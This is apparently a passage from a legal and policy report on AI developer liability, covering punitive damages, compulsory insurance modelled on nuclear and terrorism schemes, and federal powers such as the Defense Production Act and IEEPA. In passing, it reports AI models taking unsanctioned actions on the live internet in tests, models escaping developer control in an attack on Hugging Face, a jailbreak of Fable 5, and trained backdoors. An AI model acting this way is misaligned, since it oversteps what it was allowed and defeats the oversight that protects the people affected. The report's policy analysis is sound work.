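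The phrase "law or regulation" in the 2025 ban would have given plaintiffs a good argument that their claims survived. Goldman thought at the time, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that the ban's effect on lawsuits like *Garcia* would depend on its final wording.

Federal safety rules can also displace tort claims without mentioning them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal officials had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices. A developer might make the same argument if Congress set up a system for approving models and an approved model then caused harm. The argument would be harder to base on the administration's current framework, which is voluntary and unpublished.

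## Can damages and compulsory insurance prevent a catastrophe no developer could pay for?

People who win a tort case can collect only what the defendant owns or has insured. That is enough for most injuries, but a frontier model might help cause a disaster that costs more than its developer is worth. The victims would then go partly unpaid, and the developer would have had too little financial reason to prevent the disaster because it could not lose more than it had. Governments have dealt with this problem in other dangerous industries by requiring insurance. Gabriel Weil also proposes that courts award far larger damages after smaller accidents.

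### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident that would make them liable for $100,000 than one that would make them liable for $30,000. They therefore take too little care, and may take up a dangerous activity that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

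Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 billion ÷ 10,000 = $50 million. A developer worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $100,000. A $5 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $25 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50,000, so a developer that cared only about money would not install it.

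Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful defendant owes nothing in a negligence case. But being careful could save this developer at most $100,000, so it would have no financial reason to spend $5 million.

A developer worth $1.5 trillion might still be unable to pay $500 billion in claims, because most of its value would consist of expected future profits, which the disaster might destroy. Customers would leave, and governments might ban the company from operating. If its value fell by 80%, only $300 billion would remain to meet the claims, and a hurried sale might raise much less.

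Such a developer could still have a strong reason to prevent the disaster. Its owners would lose their $1.5 trillion however little the victims received, so their expected loss would be $150 million, three times the expected harm. For a company this large, the main problem may be compensating the victims. Deterrence would fail again for a larger disaster. If the model had the same chance of causing a pandemic that did $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm would be $1 billion, but the owners' expected loss would still be only $150 million.

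In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout, who works for the specialist insurer Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay and many start-ups could not, but found OpenAI and Anthropic hard to assess. The figures are already out of date, as Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and it is now worth more than $1 trillion.

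Trout concludes that developers' inability to pay damages in full is not the industry's main problem. Developers are racing for market share, their rivals benefit from safety research without paying for it, and founders tend to be overconfident. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is a guess about two people, but a founder who believes a disaster is impossible will not spend much to avoid liability for one.

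### Punitive damages for near-misses

Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation, to punish or deter. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using them to make developers pay for a catastrophe in advance. A court can do little after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or stops the legal system from working. But the same conduct may first cause smaller accidents, and a court could add the expected cost of the disaster to the award in one of those cases.

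Suppose the release in the example also has a 1% chance of causing a near-miss that costs $10 million. For the developer to expect to pay the extra $50 million, the punitive award must be $50 million ÷ 0.01 = $5 billion, or 500 times the compensation.

The developer worth $1 billion could not pay that either, so its expected loss from the near-miss would be about 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. This is a hundred times the $100,000 it stood to lose before, but only a fifth of the expected harm from the catastrophe.

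To calculate the award, a court must also estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $50 billion, and if it were 1 in 100,000, $500 million. Experts could reasonably disagree by that much.

Weil's proposal depends on near-misses happening. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that liability handles uninsurable risks badly if they are unlikely to produce such warnings. Recent tests give some reason to expect warnings. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an August finding by the UK AI Security Institute that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. But there might be no comparable warning before a model helped someone make a biological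 weapon.

Developers might also learn to prevent the near-misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of his article summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil answers that the award should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. A developer would owe extra damages only if the best precautions against the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

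The main legal obstacle is the Supreme Court's limit on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, against an insurer that had refused to settle claims against its customers. It said that few awards would satisfy due process if the ratio of punitive damages to compensation exceeded single digits. In the example, a ratio of nine allows $90 million in punitive damages. With a 1% chance of a near-miss, the developer would expect to pay $900,000, less than 2% of the $50 million. The Court had already rejected a ratio of exactly 500 in *BMW v. Gore* (1996), which concerned a repainted car.

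In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples. The best is probably *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensation. It did so partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did, but that harm would have fallen on the company that won the award. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the case.

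Courts usually also require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil argues that this makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence, because compensation alone deters too little whether or not the defendant was reckless. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to change this. A legislature could drop the requirement, and a statutory formula would give developers fair warning, which the Court considered important in *Gore*. But no legislature can waive due process, so an award of 500 times compensation would remain doubtful.

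### How an insurer could act before the harm

Weil would combine these damages with compulsory insurance. The required coverage would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, which the developer would predict before training and measure before deployment. A developer could go ahead only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy.

Before selling the policy, the insurer would examine the developer's test results, security and past incidents, and could send its own auditors. It could then require particular safeguards as a condition of cover, much as cyber insurers often require two-step logins. If the insurer thought the model too dangerous, it could refuse cover, and the developer could not legally proceed without insurance, even if no official had decided that the model was unsafe.

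The premium would give the developer a reason to cooperate. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of a policy's limit (the most it can pay out) for cover up to a few hundred million dollars. A developer with a $300 million policy would save $12 million a year by moving from the top of that range to the bottom. That would be enough to pay for the $5 million safeguard that the $1 billion developer in the example had no reason to buy.

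Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Shavell showed that if it can, compulsory full cover leads to the right amount of care. Otherwise, the developer pays the same premium however careful it is and has no financial reason to take care, so the requirement makes accidents more likely. According to Trout, Weil would reduce this problem by having the policy pay only after the developer had lost all its own assets.

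Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of their own money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep parties with few assets out of activities they ought to be able to carry on. The $1 billion developer could afford a premium reflecting its $50 million expected cost, but not a $500 billion reserve.

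Insurers can pay only a limited amount too. If the developer bought $20 billion of cover, it and its insurer would together have $21 billion at stake. At odds of 1 in 10,000, their expected loss would be $2.1 million, about 4% of the expected harm. The insurer would still have a strong reason to prevent any disaster that could cost it $20 billion, and many of the same precautions should help against larger ones.

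Liability insurance pays only what the developer legally owes. In comments to a California working group, Weil and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI warned that insurance probably won't work without liability. If the economic-loss rule stops businesses from recovering income lost in a week-long banking failure, the insurer owes them nothing and has no reason to charge the developer for that risk.

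Trout therefore prefers a mandate that covers only a few frontier developers and only catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least $2 billion or so of cover, and the policy could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Trout would also bar captives, which are insurers owned by the business they insure. A captive would rarely refuse to insure its parent, and no outsider would stand to lose money. Insurers could more easily supply the cover for a broader mandate of perhaps $100 million per company, but that would mostly cover small accidents that developers already have commercial reasons to prevent.

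### What nuclear insurance shows

The closest precedent for Trout's plan is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up the liability system for American nuclear power. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts available after an accident at a large reactor:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The plant's insurer | $500 million |
| Secondary | The owners of all 95 large reactors, in equal shares of up to $165.9 million per reactor | About $15.8 billion |
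| Above $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

Owners pay for the secondary layer only after an accident has used up the primary one, and then at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. After a severe release of radiation, they give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The largest claims so far, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and were well within the primary layer.

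Every reactor owner pays for a serious accident at any reactor, so each has a reason to care how the others run theirs. Trout also credits American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the primary cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. This is good evidence that an insurer can monitor a complicated technology. It is weaker evidence that insurance made reactors safe, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses every plant and can shut it down, powers that no American agency has over AI models.

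The cap on liability subsidizes reactor owners, because they wouldn't have to pay for all the damage from the worst accidents they might cause. Media reports put the damage to the public from the three-reactor Fukushima disaster in 2011 at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident. Supporters reply that the system guarantees victims a fund, which ordinary lawsuits might provide much later or not at all.

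The pool would be harder to copy for AI because there are so few frontier developers. If five of them shared a $15 billion secondary layer equally, each would owe $3 billion, which Alphabet could easily pay but the $1 billion developer could not. CSIS also points out that a reactor accident happens in one place, under one regulator, while a defect in a popular model could harm thousands of businesses in different industries at once.

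Trout suggests that developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and that the government could threaten to create a compulsory pool of insurers if they didn't. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Dattani co-founded AIUC, which could gain business from such a plan. A mutual would have access to the industry's own experts, but developers might hesitate to show competitors an unreleased model. Members that all wanted to release risky models might also agree to be lenient.

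### Government cover for terrorism

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and has the government share their largest losses. Under the current terms, if the Treasury certifies an attack, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a national limit of $100 billion. The government charges insurers nothing in advance but can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

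The programme keeps insurance available but was never a serious way to prevent attacks, since the owner of an office building can do little about terrorists. An AI developer has much more control over whether its model causes a disaster, so free government cover would weaken its reasons to be careful. A July 2026 report by AIUC, Aon and other companies, whose 37 authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, says the terrorism programme works as a subsidy. It also cites evidence of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss.

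CSIS therefore prefers the nuclear arrangement for AI, in which federal money is available only after the industry's own runs out. The July report suggests about $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Taxpayers or victims would still bear more than 90% of the cost of the $500 billion disaster. If the government promised to cover the rest, it would at least need to charge developers in advance, and it would face the same problem of estimating the disaster's probability.

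### What insurers sell in 2026

Most insurers are moving away from AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. In July it confirmed it was drafting more for AI agents. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to use AI exclusions, and cites The Information's report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests. W. R. Berkley proposed one of the broadest, which would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers may still cover AI risks after an exclusion is approved. AIG, for example, has filed for one but says it has no plans to use it.

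Frontier developers can buy far less insurance than Trout's mandate would require. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. If the chance of a full payout is 1 in 10,000, the insurer's expected loss on a $300 million policy is only $30,000. Specialist insurers mostly serve businesses that use AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC requires customers to meet its own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter, so it already does on a small scale what supporters hope a mandate would achieve.

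Developers' older insurance policies may also not cover claims about a model's design. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of social media addiction lawsuits alleging negligent design.

CSIS warns in a report that a lack of insurance could stop AI adoption. That could happen, but the warning looks exaggerated, since businesses are adopting AI quickly and many still have insurance policies that don't mention it. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, sponsored the report, and one of the report's four recommendations is to license such checks. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less worried, arguing that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market will develop, as it did for hacking. Their argument is convincing for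 routine losses, but hacking insurance took about 20 years to mature and still could not cover a $500 billion loss.

Lawmakers have shown little interest in compulsory insurance. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal AI LEAD Act don't require developers to buy it, although the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for a mandate modelled on the nuclear industry's. In the autumn, the Trump administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). More liability would make insurance more valuable to developers but would not oblige them to buy it.

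### Can insurers judge the risk?

Insurance normally depends on customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims, and $130 million will almost always be enough to pay them. If the losses instead all come from a defect in one model that every customer uses, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion of claims in the other. The average cost is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year.

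A mandate on developers would partly avoid this problem, because one policy with a fixed limit would replace thousands of separate ones. Investors could also supply some of the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up cash in advance, receive regular payments from the developer, and stand to lose the cash if a defined disaster happens. The cash would certainly be available, but bondholders are less likely than an insurer to inspect a laboratory.

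Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, doubt that insurers would make AI much safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they point to problems with cyber insurance. Companies often kept cyberattacks secret, so insurers had little data. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they set premiums mostly by a company's revenue and industry, so customers who improved their security saved little. Insurers also sent lawyers who sometimes discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, in case plaintiffs obtained the record.

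Trout answers that insurers have priced large cyberattacks fairly well. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, yet they paid out only 32.4% of that year's cyber premiums in claims. Schwarcz and Wolff give a less favorable example from 2019 and 2020, when a surge in ransomware surprised insurers and led them to double or triple many premiums. Both examples mainly concern whether insurers charged enough, and an insurer can profit every year without its customers' security improving.

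Trout's better reply is that even a crude premium can discourage a dangerous activity. If insurers charged more for every very capable model, developers would have a reason to release fewer, even if no one could tell which developer was most careful. Government inspectors would also struggle to assess a frontier model, since most of the experts work for the developers. But an agency can order a company to hand over data, whereas an insurer in a competitive market may lose the customer by asking for it.

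Better information would help both insurers and regulators. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, with confidential reporting like the system pilots use for near-misses. Schwarcz and Wolff want reporting to be compulsory. Connecticut will license up to five organisations to verify AI systems in a trial that starts in July 2027. These measures should help most with frequent, small failures. No database will contain enough catastrophes to show whether the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

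### State control of insurance

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves insurance regulation mainly to the states. A federal law overrides a state's insurance rules only if it specifically relates to the business of insurance. Congress could therefore write an AI insurance mandate that specifies what policies must cover, as it has for nuclear power and terrorism. A federal agency relying on a general power over AI safety would have a much weaker claim to override a state commissioner's approval of an AI exclusion.

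A state could also require insurance on its own, as Massachusetts did for drivers in 1927. Almost every other state followed. Drivers could find willing insurers, but a state that required $2 billion of AI cover would first have to create a market for it. Other states might also accept different policies for the same national developer.

A mutual would also need antitrust advice. The 1945 Act exempts the business of insurance from much of federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but it does not exempt boycotts. Rival developers would be fairly safe if they pooled their accident data, but they might not be if they used their insurer to agree on when each could release a model or to keep a competitor out of the market.

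### Would compulsory cover be a licence to speak?

If publishing weights is speech, a law that forbids publication without insurance looks like a licensing rule. The state could reply that it has no objection to any model and only wants victims to be paid, but a private insurer could still prevent publication without giving reasons, meeting a deadline or defending its refusal in court, all of which *Freedman* requires of government censors. Although the insurer is private, the First Amendment still binds the legislature that made its consent necessary.

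Courts have faced a similar question over marches. In *Collin v. Smith* (1978), they stopped Skokie, Illinois, from requiring liability insurance from Nazis who wanted to demonstrate there but could not find an insurer. In *iMatter Utah v. Njord* (2014), the federal appeals court for Utah and neighbouring states struck down an insurance requirement for parades on state highways because it was not narrowly tailored. A frontier model could do far more damage than a parade, so the state would have a stronger interest in requiring insurance. But hardly any cover is available above a few hundred million dollars, so a $2 billion requirement would currently amount to a ban.

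Congress could reduce the risk by requiring every developer above a computing threshold to stay insured from the start of training, and fining those that did not. The duty would then apply to a dangerous business whether or not it published anything. A compulsory insurance pool, required to quote every developer a price by a deadline, would ensure that coverage was available. But if officials influenced that price, a developer could compare it to the parade fee that the Supreme Court struck down in *Forsyth County*.

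### Insuring the four cases

Compulsory insurance suits a hosted model best. The developer has revenue to pay the premium, and the insurer can inspect safeguards, require logs and demand changes when it renews the policy. When Amazon reported the jailbreak of Fable 5, an insurer with $2 billion at stake would have had good reason to check the report and ask for a better filter. The insurer probably could not have acted as fast as Commerce did, unless its contract let it suspend cover immediately.

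For published weights, the insurer has to assess and price the risk before release. Developers usually buy liability cover a year at a time, but copies of a model may circulate for decades, so a mandate would have to require a much longer policy or a fund that the developer pays into at the start. If courts excuse the developer whenever someone else has removed a model's safeguards, the insurer will expect few successful claims and charge too little, even for a very dangerous release. A mandate would be much more effective if the legislature also made developers strictly liable for harm from foreseeable modifications.

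Weil's insurance requirement applies to training, so it would cover a model that its developer uses internally, which a requirement that began only at deployment would miss. The insurer could learn about an unannounced model because a developer that concealed it would risk losing its cover. This is an advantage over export controls and customer checks. Before the July test, an insurer might also have asked OpenAI how it would contain its models.

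The resulting attack on Hugging Face is almost exactly the kind of near-miss Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but involved models escaping their developer's control. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI has not agreed. Before a court could order OpenAI to pay for the larger risk, Hugging Face would need a successful claim for its own losses, which the economic-loss rule may prevent, and would usually have to show that OpenAI was reckless.

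A Chinese developer that only publishes weights has no reason to obey an American insurance mandate. Congress could require American cloud companies that host its models, and businesses that modify them, to buy insurance, and their insurers might insist on testing a model before covering it. A criminal who runs the model on a private server would buy no insurance, so a hospital attacked with it would depend on its own policy. That policy might pay for repairs after an ordinary attack, but according to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

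## What can national-security statutes order an AI developer to do?

Several federal statutes let the president or an agency order private companies to act for national security reasons. Congress wrote them for arms factories, foreign assets, patents and atomic bombs, so the conditions for using them cover only some AI models. The most useful orders for safety would require a developer to test a model, report on it, pause its training or release, or keep it secret.

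### Priority contracts under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Title I lets the president require a company to accept a federal contract and perform it before its other work. The president only has to consider this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president can use this power without any foreign connection, so it also covers purely American developers.

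Presidents have read "national defense" broadly. Trump applied it to energy shortfalls in October (Jeyaretnam 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have kept expanding the definition to subsidise favoured industries. The statute's own definition includes protecting critical infrastructure, so it would probably cover a model that can break into a power company's network.

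An agency could use a priority contract to get access to a model ahead of other customers and have its own experts test it by attacking it. But Commerce's regulations generally let a supplier reject an order for something it makes only for itself and has not sold in the past two years. A developer could try to use this exception to withhold an unreleased model, though Commerce can override the exception.

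In February 2026 the government threatened to use the DPA for the opposite purpose, to remove a developer's restrictions. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government chose the supply-chain designation. In August the judge found the two threats hard to reconcile, since the DPA threat treated the company as essential to national security.

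The DPA order might have worked. A supplier can normally reject a priority contract if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. The Pentagon would have replied that the software was the same with or without the usage policy. The court found that the limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. The government would have had a weaker case if it had needed Anthropic to retrain Claude, because that looks more like ordering a new product.

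An order of this kind can also limit what victims recover, because Section 707 of the DPA protects companies from damages for acts that result from complying with an order. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under government orders sued the government for reimbursement of their settlements with veterans. The Supreme Court refused because the section gives companies immunity from liability but doesn't entitle them to reimbursement. A developer forced to supply an unrestricted model could plead the same immunity if the model injured someone, and the victim might then recover nothing from the developer or the government.

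### Why the DPA is a poor basis for forbidding release

A priority contract requires the developer to serve the government first, after which it can sell the model to everyone else. To stop a release, officials would need the other power in Title I, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Commerce's regulations provide for allocation orders that tell a company to stop producing something or not to use it.

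There is a precedent for a prohibition in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency barred companies from exporting certain respirators, surgical masks and gloves without its approval, because American hospitals were short of them. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without causing appreciable hardship in that market. But a developer can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, and giving the Pentagon a copy leaves no fewer for anyone else. The government's concern about a dangerous model is that too many people would have it, rather than that there would be a shortage.

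Chips are a better fit because they are scarce. The president could order a cloud company to move 30,000 chips from a training run to defence work, which would halt the run. The order would be defensible only if the military needed the chips. If they sat idle, a court would have good reason to think the shortage was a pretext.

The DPA no longer lets officials seize a model's weights. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

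### Section 705 and reports on AI models

The DPA's most useful power for AI safety is gathering information. Section 705 lets the president require reports, records and sworn testimony from any person, and inspect their premises and property, when this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and Commerce has long used it to survey industries such as semiconductors. Someone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously.

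President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which also proposed the cloud reports on foreign customers, relied on the DPA for a separate duty on developers. Commerce was to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was only 10²³. The reports had to cover:

- training plans and the security of the training process;
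- who held the model's weights and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the DPA to compel developers to report. In September BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

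The reporting duty began before or during training and did not depend on a sale, an export or a foreign customer. It therefore covered American developers' internal models, which most other instruments do not cover. Revoking the order removed the instruction to Commerce but did not change section 705, so a president could require the reports again without a new statute.

There is a convincing case for using section 705 of the DPA to ask about test results and security measures, because officials cannot judge whether the AI industry can support the military without knowing whether its models are reliable and whether spies can steal them. Opponents could argue that the DPA is about producing enough for defence, and that section 705 does not let an agency supervise an industry's safety. This objection is stronger against a question about, for example, a chatbot's political views, which would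 also raise a First Amendment problem.

Officials can use section 705 to obtain test results more easily than to make a developer run tests. Biden's order called for the results of relevant testing, so a developer that had done little testing would have had little to report. Officials might argue that their right to inspect "property" lets them run the model themselves, but that would be an ambitious reading of words Congress wrote with factories and ledgers in mind. If a report showed that a model was extremely dangerous, officials would need a different statute to stop it.

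### The Act's expiry date

Most of the DPA, including section 705, expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. It lapsed in October and November 2025. At the time, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, though they could arguably place orders under existing ones.

The DPA's powers now run until 11 December 2026. The August draft of a stopgap funding law moved the expiry date from 30 September (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), and Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). In early December, Congress was still negotiating the next extension of government funding, and the Senate's majority leader had taken a procedural step towards combining it with the annual defence bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to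 Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). Congress used last year's defence bill to extend the DPA, so it could do so again.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the DPA to 2031 but narrow Title I. Under the bill, the president could use priority powers only after declaring a national emergency or natural disaster, or during a public health emergency. This requirement would not protect AI developers much, because a president who wanted to use Title I against one could declare an emergency first. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have attached a rewrite of the DPA to the defence bill. The rewrite would have limited some controls over the civilian market to one year, which the president could extend by up to 180 days.

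Four DPA provisions do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One lets competing companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. If five developers agreed among themselves to pause training, they might break antitrust law. This provision could protect them if the president found a direct threat to national defence and the attorney general approved the agreement. It may be the best way to use the DPA for a pause, but no developer would have to join.

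### Sanctions and the Berman Amendment

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies only when both the threat and the property involved have a foreign link. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The government can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and require records and reports about those dealings. Its orders bind anyone subject to US jurisdiction, and a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury runs most of the resulting sanctions.

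US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. The Treasury could therefore plausibly forbid an American developer to serve named foreigners, but IEEPA would not let it stop the developer from serving Americans. If officials argued that having foreign shareholders makes a developer foreign-linked property, courts would probably resist, because that reading would bring most large American companies under emergency powers.

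Congress added another limit in 1988, usually called the Berman Amendment. It bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". A 1994 revision made clear that the format does not matter and listed examples, including films, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds.

Courts have used the amendment to block an attempt to ban foreign software. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to prohibit transactions with TikTok's owner. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions later that year, finding that they would probably regulate the videos, photographs and other informational materials that users exchanged. President Biden withdrew the order in 2021. The rulings help explain why Congress wrote a separate statute for TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

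Whether the Berman Amendment covers model weights is uncertain. The argument for coverage is that a weights file consists entirely of information and exists before anyone downloads it, and Congress said the format was irrelevant. But the amendment's listed examples are things people read, watch or listen to, and nobody downloads weights for that purpose. In the TikTok cases, the judges protected what users posted, not the app as a piece of technology. Legion LegalTech argued in its June lawsuit that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials, but the case ended before the court ruled on this. The argument is probably stronger for the outputs than for the model.

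A sanctions order would also face the question of whether a published model is property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury could not sanction certain cryptocurrency software that ran automatically and that nobody could alter or remove. The court reasoned that the software was not property because no one could own it or exclude anyone from using it. DeepSeek likewise cannot recall or control a copy of its model on a server in Ohio. A user of freely published weights would certainly make this comparison, although it is imperfect because a developer may hold copyright in a model and license it on conditions.

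### Executive Order 13873

In May 2019 Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13873, which covers information and communications technology from "foreign adversaries". Commerce currently lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the regime of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. The order applies to transactions involving technology from a company that one of these adversaries owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. If Commerce finds that a transaction carries an undue risk of sabotage, a catastrophic risk to infrastructure or some other unacceptable risk to national security, it can prohibit Americans from acquiring, importing, installing or using the technology. It can instead allow the transaction on conditions, which might include outside testing. It can also demand information from the parties.

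These rules reach American hosts and users of a Chinese model, whom export controls largely miss. They do not help the government act against an American developer whose model concerns it. The Harvard Law Review calls the order an ill-fitting basis for the June action against Anthropic, because the order's drafters had imports in mind and it requires a foreign adversary.

Commerce first used the order to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it stopped Kaspersky, a Russian firm, from selling antivirus software in the United States. Antivirus programs have deep access to a customer's computer and receive constant updates from their maker, so the Russian government could have used Kaspersky's software to spy or cause damage. A DeepSeek chatbot running on servers in China poses a comparable risk to its users' data, but downloaded weights do not, because they can run without any connection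 to DeepSeek. To ban the weights, Commerce would need evidence of some other danger, such as a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that the developer trained the model to show in response to a particular input.

The Berman Amendment would remain an obstacle even if the evidence were good. The executive order draws its authority from IEEPA, so it cannot give Commerce a power over informational materials that IEEPA withholds from the president.

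### The 2026 debate over Chinese models

The debate intensified after Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July. The US government was reportedly considering export restrictions on Moonshot and an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were also "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. The three named companies had commercial reasons to sign, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft hosts models, and Meta has published its own.

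An executive order could not by itself give a hospital the right to sue a cloud company. It would more likely declare hosting a prohibited transaction under IEEPA, which would let the government fine the host. Officials would defend the order as a rule about a commercial service in the United States that leaves people free to import the file. The host would answer that Congress barred indirect as well as direct regulation of informational materials, and that few people could use a large model if no one were allowed to host it.

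Sanctions on Moonshot might work without settling that dispute. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. If the Treasury blocked dealings with Moonshot, a large American cloud company could not sign or pay for that agreement. It would violate the licence if it offered the model anyway. Sanctions would do much less against DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can use commercially without a separate agreement.

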